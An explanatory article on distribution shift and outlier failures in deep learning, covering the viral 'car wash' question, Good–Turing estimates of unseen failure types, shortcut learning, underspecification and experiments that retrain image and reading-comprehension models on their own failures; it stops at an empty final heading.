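# Distribution shift and outlier failures in deep learning: what fixing known failures does and does not achieve

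## What distribution shift and outlier failures are

Deep learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and they can fail on inputs that differ from those examples. One harmless case became famous in February 2026. A Mastodon user who goes by Kévin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." All four recommended walking (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

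The question is interesting because it is so easy. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it takes no specialist knowledge. The short distance is a conspicuous cue in favour of walking, but the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash overrules it. Commenters on the forum Hacker News connected the question with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a reasoning system can work out which of the countless unstated facts bear on an action.

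An error of this sort is an outlier failure, an error on an unusual input by a system that does well on ordinary inputs of the same task. When people have shown that a system fails on a specific input, that is a known failure, and known failures tend not to last. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky tells readers that the question will no longer produce the error if they try it at home, because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned." The system may still get similar questions wrong.

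### What training promises

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so as to lower its average error on a sample. Write x for an input, y for the right answer, f(x) for the network's output, and ℓ for a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. With n examples, training lowers

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. The developer wants to lower the expected loss over all the inputs the system will receive in use. The empirical risk is a fair estimate of that loss only if the training examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, meaning the same range of inputs with the same frequencies. The distribution that the training data comes from is called the training distribution. For a language model in its main phase of training, x is a stretch of text and y is the word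 or word fragment that comes next.

Rare mistakes have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one kind of question makes up a millionth of the examples and the worst possible loss on an example is 1. Getting every such question wrong then raises the average by at most a millionth, so training does almost nothing to correct these mistakes. If the sample contains no questions of this kind, training does nothing to correct them.

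*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains when reweighting training examples can correct for distribution shift. Let q(x) be the frequency of an input in training and p(x) its frequency in use. If only the frequencies have changed, a developer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each example by p(x)/q(x), so that inputs that have become more common count for more. But where q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. The network still produces an output for such inputs. The output is often good, which is why these systems are useful, but no error measured on those inputs has shaped it. If the shift can take any form, no method works. For example, if every "cat" became a "dog" tomorrow and the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the pictures would reveal the change.

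### How the data can change

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use, or the correct answers to them, differ from those in training. Textbooks classify shifts by whether the change is in P(x), how often each input occurs, or in P(y|x), how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might be given cartoons, which look different from photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

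Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. Illness is the standard example. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people with flu cough and 20% of everyone else does. When 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 17% chance of having it. When an outbreak raises the share to 30%, that chance rises to 63%. P(x) has changed because more people cough, and P(y|x) has changed too, although flu causes coughing exactly as it did before. A model trained in summer, when flu is rare, will therefore underestimate the chance of flu in winter and miss cases.

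Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, so the same kinds of inputs arrive but the right answers are different. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Collecting more of the old data doesn't help, because some of its labels are now wrong.

Researchers use these names inconsistently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, uses "label shift" for what the textbook calls concept shift.

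If the car wash question is an example of distribution shift, it is covariate shift, because the input is unusual but the right answer was "drive" before 2026 and still is. In ordinary text, a short distance probably goes with walking nearly every time. That would make distance a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Dive into Deep Learning gives a cruder example. A company developing self-driving cars trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector learned to recognize that texture, so it did very well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car.

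### Why "out of distribution" is hard to pin down

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. Somebody can check for this by looking through a few thousand training photographs of cats and dogs, but almost nobody can check the training data of a large language model. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, asks whether the models have seen anything like the car wash question before, which is the right question but has no public answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI developers are, put the average at 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found companies most opaque about their training data and training computation. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume, without verifying, that a test differs from the training data,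 sometimes because they have no access to the data.

Even if training data were published, its size would make it hard to tell which test inputs are unfamiliar to a model. This problem appeared first in image recognition. Researchers used to measure robustness with ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with added blur, compression marks and similar damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) observes that pictures scraped from the web already contain such damage, so a high score no longer shows whether a model can handle unfamiliar images or was trained on the distortions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses large subsets of a web-scale image collection that differ strictly in style from the test pictures, for instance photographs where the test has drawings. It concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising out of distribution.

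For text, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, created a clear case of out-of-distribution input by training a 25-million-parameter model from scratch on GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typing errors. Typos are therefore new to that model, but it is a toy compared with the assistants people use. When one of those assistants fails, people often infer from the failure itself that the input was out of distribution. This is circular, because the unfamiliar input is also supposed to explain the failure.

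### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

People use "outlier" for several things that call for different remedies.

A rare input is one that occurs so seldom that a finite sample contains few examples of it or none. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Gary Marcus quotes the computer scientist Phil Koopman on a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman says the driving system had not been trained on pictures of such a thing and could not identify it. Enough extra filming would presumably have supplied some. Inputs that are rare in training may also be common in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists sub-population shift, in which the same groups of inputs occur in new proportions. For example, a kind of input that made up a thousandth of the training data may make up a tenth of the inputs from a particular hospital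 or country. The larger worry is the number of rare kinds, because a distribution can have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare kinds together make up a large share of all cases.

Other inputs are of a kind that the data collection process could never have produced. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face fills the whole picture, because the training set had none. Ten times as much data collected the same way would not have fixed this, so somebody had to notice that close-ups were missing.

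An input can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Marcus borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev", which readers understand at once even though they have never seen the verb. The car wash question also looks like a case of this, since washing a car, a distance of 50 metres and a choice between walking and driving are all commonplace. A thousand parts make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so no training set covers them all, and a system has to work out the answer from the parts. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

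An adversarial input is one that somebody searched for or designed to make a system fail. Past frequencies are a poor guide to such inputs because opponents adapt after each fix. For example, when a spam filter catches all the spam it has seen, spammers write something different. Protecting a system against accidents is therefore a different goal from protecting it against opponents. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) warns that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) that natural distribution shift does not imply.

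These kinds overlap. A puzzle written to trip up a chatbot is both a new combination and an adversarial input. Failures also get more publicity than successes. Kévin's post spread because the assistants got the question wrong, and people rarely share the questions that assistants get right. A viral failure is therefore good evidence that a weakness exists, but we can't infer much from it about how often the weakness matters.

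### What a patch can change

A patch is any change that makes a system correctly handle a case it was known to fail on. Developers can patch a system in many ways, and there is no reason to expect them all to generalize equally well to other cases.

- Adding the failed input, with its right answer, to the training data should repair that input and perhaps close rewordings. Even that takes some weight of examples, since, as Danilevsky notes, a single correction competes with many millions of other pieces of data. It can also happen without anyone deciding on it, when the web text for the next model includes the viral post. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) gives a reason for caution about what such exposure buys. In its experiments with small models, one copy of a test set in the training data lifted performance past what the fitted trend allowed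 for any amount of clean training, but the gain was brittle and depended on the length of the solution and on how much randomness went into choosing words.
- Training on many inputs of the failing kind is more ambitious. In adversarial training the developer uses inputs that a search found to make the system fail. One can reasonably hope to repair the whole kind, as far as the examples spread.
- A standing instruction in the prompt leaves the parameters alone. Jo, for instance, had a model set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in order. This touches every question the model receives, so its reach could be wide, but it lasts only as long as the instruction is there.
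- Supplying facts, from a user's profile or from documents that a search retrieves, should help when the model lacks a fact. It should help less when the model has the fact and does not use it.
- Longer reasoning before the answer should help wherever the model can work the answer out from what it already has. Hay thinks this matters a good deal, and says that the models that fail the car wash question are typically small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off.
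- A filter can recognise an input and substitute a prepared answer, which changes the inputs it matches and no others. A more general filter estimates the model's uncertainty and passes doubtful cases to a person. That limits the damage without making the model any better at the question.
- A tool can take over a whole class of problems. Marcus notes that people still use calculators for arithmetic, because a calculator's procedure works on numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before. The model still has to recognise when to call the tool, and there is no obvious calculator for noticing that the car must come along.

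When a new model recommends driving to the car wash, it is hard to tell from the answer alone which of the patches above is responsible, or whether the model is simply better. Researchers therefore test models on variants, which they make by changing a known failure's wording, numbers, setting or the fact that decides the answer. In one variant from Li and colleagues, the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, so the right answer is to walk. A model that has only come to favour driving will get this variant wrong, even though it answers the original correctly.

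### How far a fix carries, and what scale does

The evidence needs to show whether a fix generalizes only to rewordings of the same question, to other errands that require bringing something along, or to unstated requirements in general. It also needs to show whether outlier failures become rarer with scale, which means the size of a model, its training data and its training computation. Fixes might barely generalize even while each new model fails less often than the last because of broader training.

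Marcus argues that handling unusual cases requires general abstractions, such as a rule against driving into large objects regardless of their orientation, and that neural networks have no good way to learn them. On this view, fixing a known failure fixes only similar cases, and new failures will keep appearing.

The opposing view is that larger models and broader data let models handle rare cases, because broader data includes more of those cases and larger models generalize better from it. Its defenders can cite *LAION-C*, in which Li and colleagues tested image recognition on six distortions meant to be new even to models trained on web-scale data. The best models matched or beat the best human observers.

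## What theory says about fixing failures one at a time

If a fix repairs only cases close to the one that prompted it, as Marcus believes, the value of fixing failures depends on how many types of failure there are and how often each occurs. Here, failures are of the same type if a single fix would remove them all. From a log of n failures, a developer can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a type not yet in the log. This chance is about N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of types that appear in the log exactly once.

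This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all the types not yet seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use the missing mass to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to account for a given share of genetic variation.

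The estimate comes from removing each failure from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the rest. The type is missing exactly when it appeared only once, which happens for N₁ of the n failures. N₁/n is therefore how often a failure was new compared with a log one failure shorter. With 10,000 failures and 2,000 types that appear once, about 20% of further failures will be of new types. If every fix works perfectly but repairs only its own type, then after everything in the log is fixed, failures will continue at about a fifth of the original rate.

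The estimate assumes that the log is a random sample and that later failures come from the same distribution. Failures people post on social media aren't a random sample, because a famous one turns up thousands of times, which lowers N₁/n. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also notes that no estimator of the missing mass has a small proportional error for every possible distribution. The estimate does better when the tail is heavy. For a standard family of heavy-tailed distributions, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the estimate's proportional error shrinks roughly as n^(−α/2), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for heavier tails. That rate is close to the best any estimator can achieve.

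### How much a thousand fixes remove

Suppose a system has one million types of failure and the i-th commonest occurs at a rate proportional to 1/i, so that the tenth commonest occurs a tenth as often as the commonest. Fixing the k commonest types removes this share of all failures:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The bottom sum is about 14.39. For k = 1,000, the top sum is about 7.49, so a thousand fixes remove 52% of failures. Ten thousand fixes remove 68%. Each tenfold increase in the number of fixes adds about 2.30 to the top sum, or another 16% of the original failures, so the first thousand fixes remove more failures than the next 99,000.

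If each type of failure is instead half as common as the one before, the most common type accounts for half of all failures and the next for a quarter. Fixing the ten most common types then removes 99.9% of failures.

Developers usually don't know which types of failure are most common, so they have to work from a log of failures. In the 1/i example, a log of 10,000 failures would contain about 5,300 types on average, and about 4,700 of those would appear only once. Fixing all 5,300 would still leave 47% of failures. Fixing every type in a log of a million failures would leave 15%. In the halving example, a log of 10,000 failures would typically contain one or two types that appear only once, and fixing every type in the log would leave about 0.01% of failures.

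### Koopman's argument about driving

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman uses this kind of arithmetic to argue against relying on road testing. He imagines a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers see only about 1% of them. Fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

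The car has the same failure rate in both cases, and testers log about 1,000 surprises in each, but the Good–Turing estimate differs. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any appear in the log only once, whereas if there are 100,000, nearly every kind in the log appears only once and N₁/n is about 99%.

Koopman's second case assumes that all kinds are equally rare, which is even less favourable to patching than the 1/i example. The case is hypothetical, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his next slide. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he also wrote only that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Liu and Feng (2022) wrote in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* that nobody had rigorously defined the long-tail problem or analysed its properties.

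Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that a failure's harm matters as well as its frequency. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball Grand Prize are 1 in 292 million, so a training set of a million tickets would probably contain no jackpot, though the jackpot is what people buy tickets for. N₁/n counts every failure equally, regardless of harm, so a developer could greatly reduce the missing mass and still leave most of the danger in place.

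The essay also explains why there might be so many types. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks similar to a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign and then drive on, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it around. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all in the training data, but the right action depends on how they are combined. Koopman concludes that developers can't catch every such case and that the useful question is whether they can catch enough of them. But he also defines any mistake by a self-driving car as an edge case, equipment defects aside, so the fact that cars fail on edge cases is not evidence of how heavy the tail is.

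Repeating the same tests doesn't help much either. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which engineers debug a system until it passes a set of tests but remove only the bugs those tests can find. The remaining bugs may differ only subtly from ones the tests cover.

### Why a fix may stay local

This arithmetic assumes that each fix removes one type of failure. How much a type includes depends on what the network has learned, and there are several reasons to think a fix might not extend far beyond the failure it targets.

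A network may fail on new kinds of data because it has learned a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

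At least three rules classify the training pictures correctly: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An ordinary test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so all three rules work on it too. With the standard classification loss, a network also tends to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works, because few errors are left to correct.

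Suppose a developer notices that this network misclassifies a star at the top left and adds a few such pictures to the training data. The network might learn to use shape. It might instead keep the position rule with an exception for those pictures, or switch to counting white pixels, which works in every position but fails when the objects change size. The known failure disappears in all three cases. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar failed repair to an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

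A related reason is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on the usual test. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. In an invented example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two models fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak and the second predicts under 5%.

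The same thing happens in deep learning. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and other chance elements of training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its score on damaged ones. The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. The models' scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test.

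These differences may explain why some failures vanish from one model to the next. If a shortcut is the best rule for the training data, every network trained on that data should tend to learn it. If several rules fit the data equally well, training again with another seed may remove a failure that nobody fixed, and may also create a new one. D'Amour and colleagues show this mathematically for a simple network whose first layer is random. For any one such network, they can find a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error. That shift hardly affects an independently trained network with the same ordinary error, but a different shift does. Replacing the first network with the second would therefore appear to solve the problem but leave users just as exposed to failures from small shifts.

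### Marcus's argument and Elman's reply

Marcus's case goes back to experiments with much smaller networks. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he describes training networks with one hidden layer to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen but systematically failed on odd ones. A table in Marcus (2003), *Relations between Variables*, gives a small example. The training inputs are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with itself as the right output, and when the test input is 1111, people answer 1111.

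Training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the connections from the last input unit never change, and the last output unit learns only to produce 0. Given 1111, the trained network therefore tends to answer 1110. Training on more even numbers wouldn't help, because none of them ends in 1.

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, generalises from this. He argues that the popular networks of the time couldn't learn to extend a universal rule, such as "the output equals the input", beyond what he calls the training space, roughly the range of feature values that the examples cover. His claim is about learning, since such a network could represent the rule if somebody set its connections by hand. He also accepts that no data alone can settle which rule is correct. If 2 goes with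 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, then 7 might go with 7, or with 6 if the rule treats odd numbers differently. People choose 7, and he objects that the networks don't.

The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He agreed that a network can't respond sensibly to a feature that never varied in training, but found this unremarkable, since kittens raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop brain cells that respond to them. He thought it mattered more whether a network can use familiar things in new combinations.

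To test this, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. He chose 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network's predictions followed the raw counts, so it gave "boy" a low probability of following "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it treated "boy" as an acceptable object. Because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", the network had come to represent it similarly, and what it had learned about the other words carried over. The network didn't generalise when it had too few examples, and it was less likely to predict a word in a position where it had never appeared if that word was common everywhere else.

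The two results are compatible, and most failures of today's language models look more like Elman's case. The words in a question about washing a car appear in many contexts, so the exact mechanism behind the binary example doesn't apply. Marcus told Hoffmann that networks with many layers still break down far from their training data, which may be true, but the argument about even numbers doesn't prove it. Elman's experiment shows that a small network can fill one kind of gap after enough training, but it didn't measure how often a large network fills the gaps that matter.

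### A bound on error in a new setting

Learning theory offers a guarantee for a classifier that moves from one distribution to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier with two possible answers. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

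- Source error is how often the classifier is wrong on inputs like those in training. Developers can estimate it with an ordinary test.
- D measures how different the inputs are, in ways that matter to this kind of classifier. Take any two classifiers of the kind in question and compare how often they disagree on a sample of source inputs and on a sample of target inputs. D is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Neither sample needs labels.
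- The square-root term allows for the luck of the draw. It shrinks as m, the number of inputs in each sample, grows. It increases with v, the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers this kind of classifier can produce.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this kind could achieve.

A developer can't determine λ from unlabelled data alone. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, as in the textbook example, D would be zero, and the old classifier's source error might be zero too. But any classifier that is right about a picture under the old labels would be wrong about it under the new ones, so λ would be 1, and the bound would correctly allow the old classifier to be wrong on every target picture. To rule this out, a developer needs labelled target data or a reason to believe that the correct labels haven't changed.

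The guarantee is also weak for very flexible networks. With a VC dimension of one million and a billion unlabelled inputs from each side, the square-root term alone is about 0.83, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. A bound this large can't rule out failure, but it isn't evidence that a network will fail. Like the training loss, the bound concerns average error, which a rare type of failure hardly affects. To get a guarantee for one such type, the developer would need a sample of it, and no sample exists if the failure hasn't happened yet.

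Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a case close to patching, in which a developer adds a few labelled target examples to a large source set. If the target examples get weight α and the source examples get 1 − α, the gap between the weighted error and the target error is at most (1 − α)(½D + λ). Giving target examples more weight narrows this gap but makes the result depend more on a small sample. The theory supports adding examples from the setting where a system fails, provided they are representative of that setting, which many copies of a single viral question would not be.

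### When many failures share a cause

The main reply to the pessimistic arithmetic is that failures may have common causes. Geirhos and colleagues themselves argue that many neural network failures are connected because they come from the same shortcuts. In the star and moon example, the network misclassifies every misplaced star and moon for the same reason. Randomizing the positions throughout the training data would make the position rule useless and could remove all of those failures at once.

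If one shortcut causes all the even-numbered types in the earlier example of a million failure types with rates proportional to 1/i, removing it eliminates 48% of failures, nearly as much as the thousand separate fixes did. The developer can then fix the remaining types one by one, starting with the most common.

| Number of fixes | Failures removed if every type needs its own fix | Failures removed if half the types share a cause |
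|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 48% |
| 10 | 20% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 86% |

If the million types came from just ten causes, ten fixes would remove them all. Someone who sorted failures by what happened instead of by cause would still see an equally heavy tail. The Good–Turing estimate therefore depends heavily on how a type is defined. A developer who treats every failed question as its own type will find that nearly all of them are new, even if they share a single cause.

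Fixing one type of failure could also remove others, even if they don't all share one major cause. Suppose each fix has a one in a thousand chance of removing each of the other types. After fixes for the thousand most common types, only 37% of the other types would remain, leaving 18% of the original failures instead of the 48% left without these side effects. Nobody would notice this by testing one fix, because a single fix would reduce other failures by only 0.1%.

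Small harmful side effects can add up too. If each fix introduces new failures equal to 0.02% of the original total, a thousand fixes remove 52% of the original failures but add new ones equal to 20%. In this example, each fix after about the 350th adds more failures than it removes, because the remaining types are so rare.

Even when several failures share a cause, fixing one may not fix the others. The developer has to find the cause and change the training so that the network no longer relies on it, because a handful of corrected examples may only teach exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues report that changing training data to block a specific shortcut worked for image classifiers that relied too much on texture, whereas adding more data rarely removed shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that making a network learn the right kind of rule need not reduce its accuracy on the usual test.

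### What has to be measured

Theory doesn't predict how far a fix generalizes, so researchers have to measure this on variants of the failure that the developer did not use to make the fix, including variants with a different right answer. They also need to check whether the model got worse on other inputs. Small effects can add up over many fixes, so testing the model after a thousand fixes may reveal changes that testing each fix separately would miss.

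Theory also doesn't give the distribution of failures for a real system, so developers would have to estimate it from random samples of use. If N₁/n stays high as the log grows, most failures still belong to types that nobody has seen. To tell whether the old answers still apply, developers also need correct answers for a sample of the new inputs.

Underspecification also makes a control group necessary. Suppose a developer patches a model, retrains it and finds that a failure is gone. The patch may have removed it, or a new random seed may have. To find out, the developer would have to train several models with the patch and several without it, then compare how often the failure and its variants occur in each group.

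## Experiments that train models on their own failures

Researchers have trained image classifiers, reading systems and chatbots on the kinds of input they got wrong, then tested them on variants of those inputs. Some of the fixes affected only inputs very similar to those used in training, while others changed the models' behavior much more broadly than anyone intended.

### Noise in photographs

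In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) damaged photographs in twelve ways, such as blurring them, rotating them or adding noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. They handled nearly every kind of damage better than three well-known networks. Those networks had trained on undamaged pictures, so the researchers then trained new ones on damaged pictures.

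A network trained on one kind of image damage beat human observers on that kind by a large margin, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds. The clearest example involves uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on the other.

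Adding variety to the training data did little to help networks handle noise they had not been trained on. The researchers trained two further networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out one of the two noises. Each network did well on all eight kinds, but it got only 11% to 14% of pictures right on the noise it had not seen, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a better result from a gentler version of the same idea. They further trained a network that could already classify ordinary photographs, adding random noise of a tuned strength to half of the pictures. On the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C, accuracy on damage other than noise, such as blur, fog and compression, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on undamaged pictures hardly changed.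 Based on the published averages, accuracy on the test's three kinds of noise rose from about 27% to about 59%, so the gain on other damage was about a seventh of the gain on noise.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise. Those experiments also trained networks from scratch, so noise strength may not fully explain the difference. The 2020 figures probably overstate the benefit slightly, because the researchers chose the noise strength that gave the best results on ImageNet-C itself.

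In the same paper, adversarial training on pictures with tiny, calculated changes raised one network's accuracy under such an attack from 18.1% to 58.5%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. Similar training also hurt a larger network, with fog and low contrast among the worst cases. Part of the loss is a general decline, since accuracy on undamaged pictures also fell, from 75.2% to 60.5%. Earlier studies on smaller image sets had reported that adversarial training could help with ordinary damage, so whether it helps or hurts, and by how much, may depend on the task.

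### A reading system and its distractors

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) includes a clear test of training a model on its own failures. It uses SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. In one example, the paragraph is about Nikola Tesla, the question is which city he moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague.

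"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tried to fool systems by adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph they had to read. The sentence resembled the question but didn't answer it, such as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." A program changed names, numbers and other key words in the question, chose a fake answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar.

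Sixteen published systems had an average F1 score of 75.4 without the extra sentences and 36.4 with them. F1 measures how much the words of a system's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and a perfect score is 100. A randomly chosen extra sentence lowered people's score only slightly, from 92.6 to 89.2. In four of the systems, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the extra sentence.

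Jia and Liang then trained one copy of a system, BiDAF, from scratch on the original data plus uncorrected distractors for the training questions, and a control copy on the original data alone. They tested both copies on the usual distractors and on a modified set, which placed the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used a different list of fake answers (for example, "Charles Babbage" replaced "Jeff Dean").

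| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Usual distractors | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified distractors | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on the usual distractors recovered 87% of the score lost to them, but only 12% of the score lost to the modified ones. The system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers on the old list. Both rules work well on the training data without requiring much reading comprehension. Because the modified set changed both the distractors' position and the fake answers, the experiment doesn't show which rule mattered more.

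A developer who had tested systems only on new distractors of the usual kind would have thought the problem nearly solved. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) also concludes that these training examples gave systems new superficial patterns to exploit. It reports that much more varied distractors made systems more robust, so at least some of the failure came from how the first examples were made.

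### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

A program that follows fixed rules produces examples with the same quirks, and people should do better because they can try anything. Usually, a worker writes questions while seeing the model's answers, and the developer pays a bonus for each question the model gets wrong. The developer then trains on those questions.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested one round of this by randomly assigning workers to one of three tasks: writing questions to fool the language model BERT, writing questions to fool another model, ELECTRA, or writing questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and earned the same basic pay. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, from which the researchers drew training sets of equal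 size with the same number of questions per passage.

Training on the adversarial questions usually helped models answer other adversarial questions. For example, one earlier test used questions that people had written to fool a model called RoBERTa. On that test, a RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On twelve datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better, and for BERT the advantage was significant on nine of them. The table gives BERT's rate of exactly right answers on the fooling questions and on three of the outside datasets.

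| BERT's extra training (11,300 questions) | New questions that had fooled BERT | Biomedical | News | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 34.4% | 23.5% | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | 37.7% | 30.3% | 29.6% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary questions | 33.6% | 35.1% | 32.0% | 28.6% |

In the first column, training on ordinary questions repaired BERT's failures about as well as training on other failures did. Chance variation from retraining can't fully explain this, because RoBERTa and ELECTRA, trained on BERT's original data, got under 8% of the same questions exactly right. BERT had first learned from questions from a different source, and much of its trouble seems to have been with questions that paid workers write, whether or not the workers were trying to be difficult. RoBERTa, however, scored higher after training on the fooling questions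 (49.2%) than on ordinary ones (42.9%).

Selecting for failure also skews the data. Among questions beginning with a question word, the ordinary test sample had 148 that began with "when", but the sample of questions that had fooled BERT had only 50. BERT was probably already good at dates, so writers seeking a bonus learned to avoid them. Among 100 questions examined from each set, the adversarial ones more often required numerical reasoning. This may explain an exception among the outside datasets. DROP tests numerical reasoning and was also built adversarially, and RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on adversarial questions, compared with 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

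Mixing the new questions with the original training data reduced the disadvantage of the adversarial questions but often didn't eliminate it. A log of failures is therefore a poor training set on its own, because it leaves out what the model already does well.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

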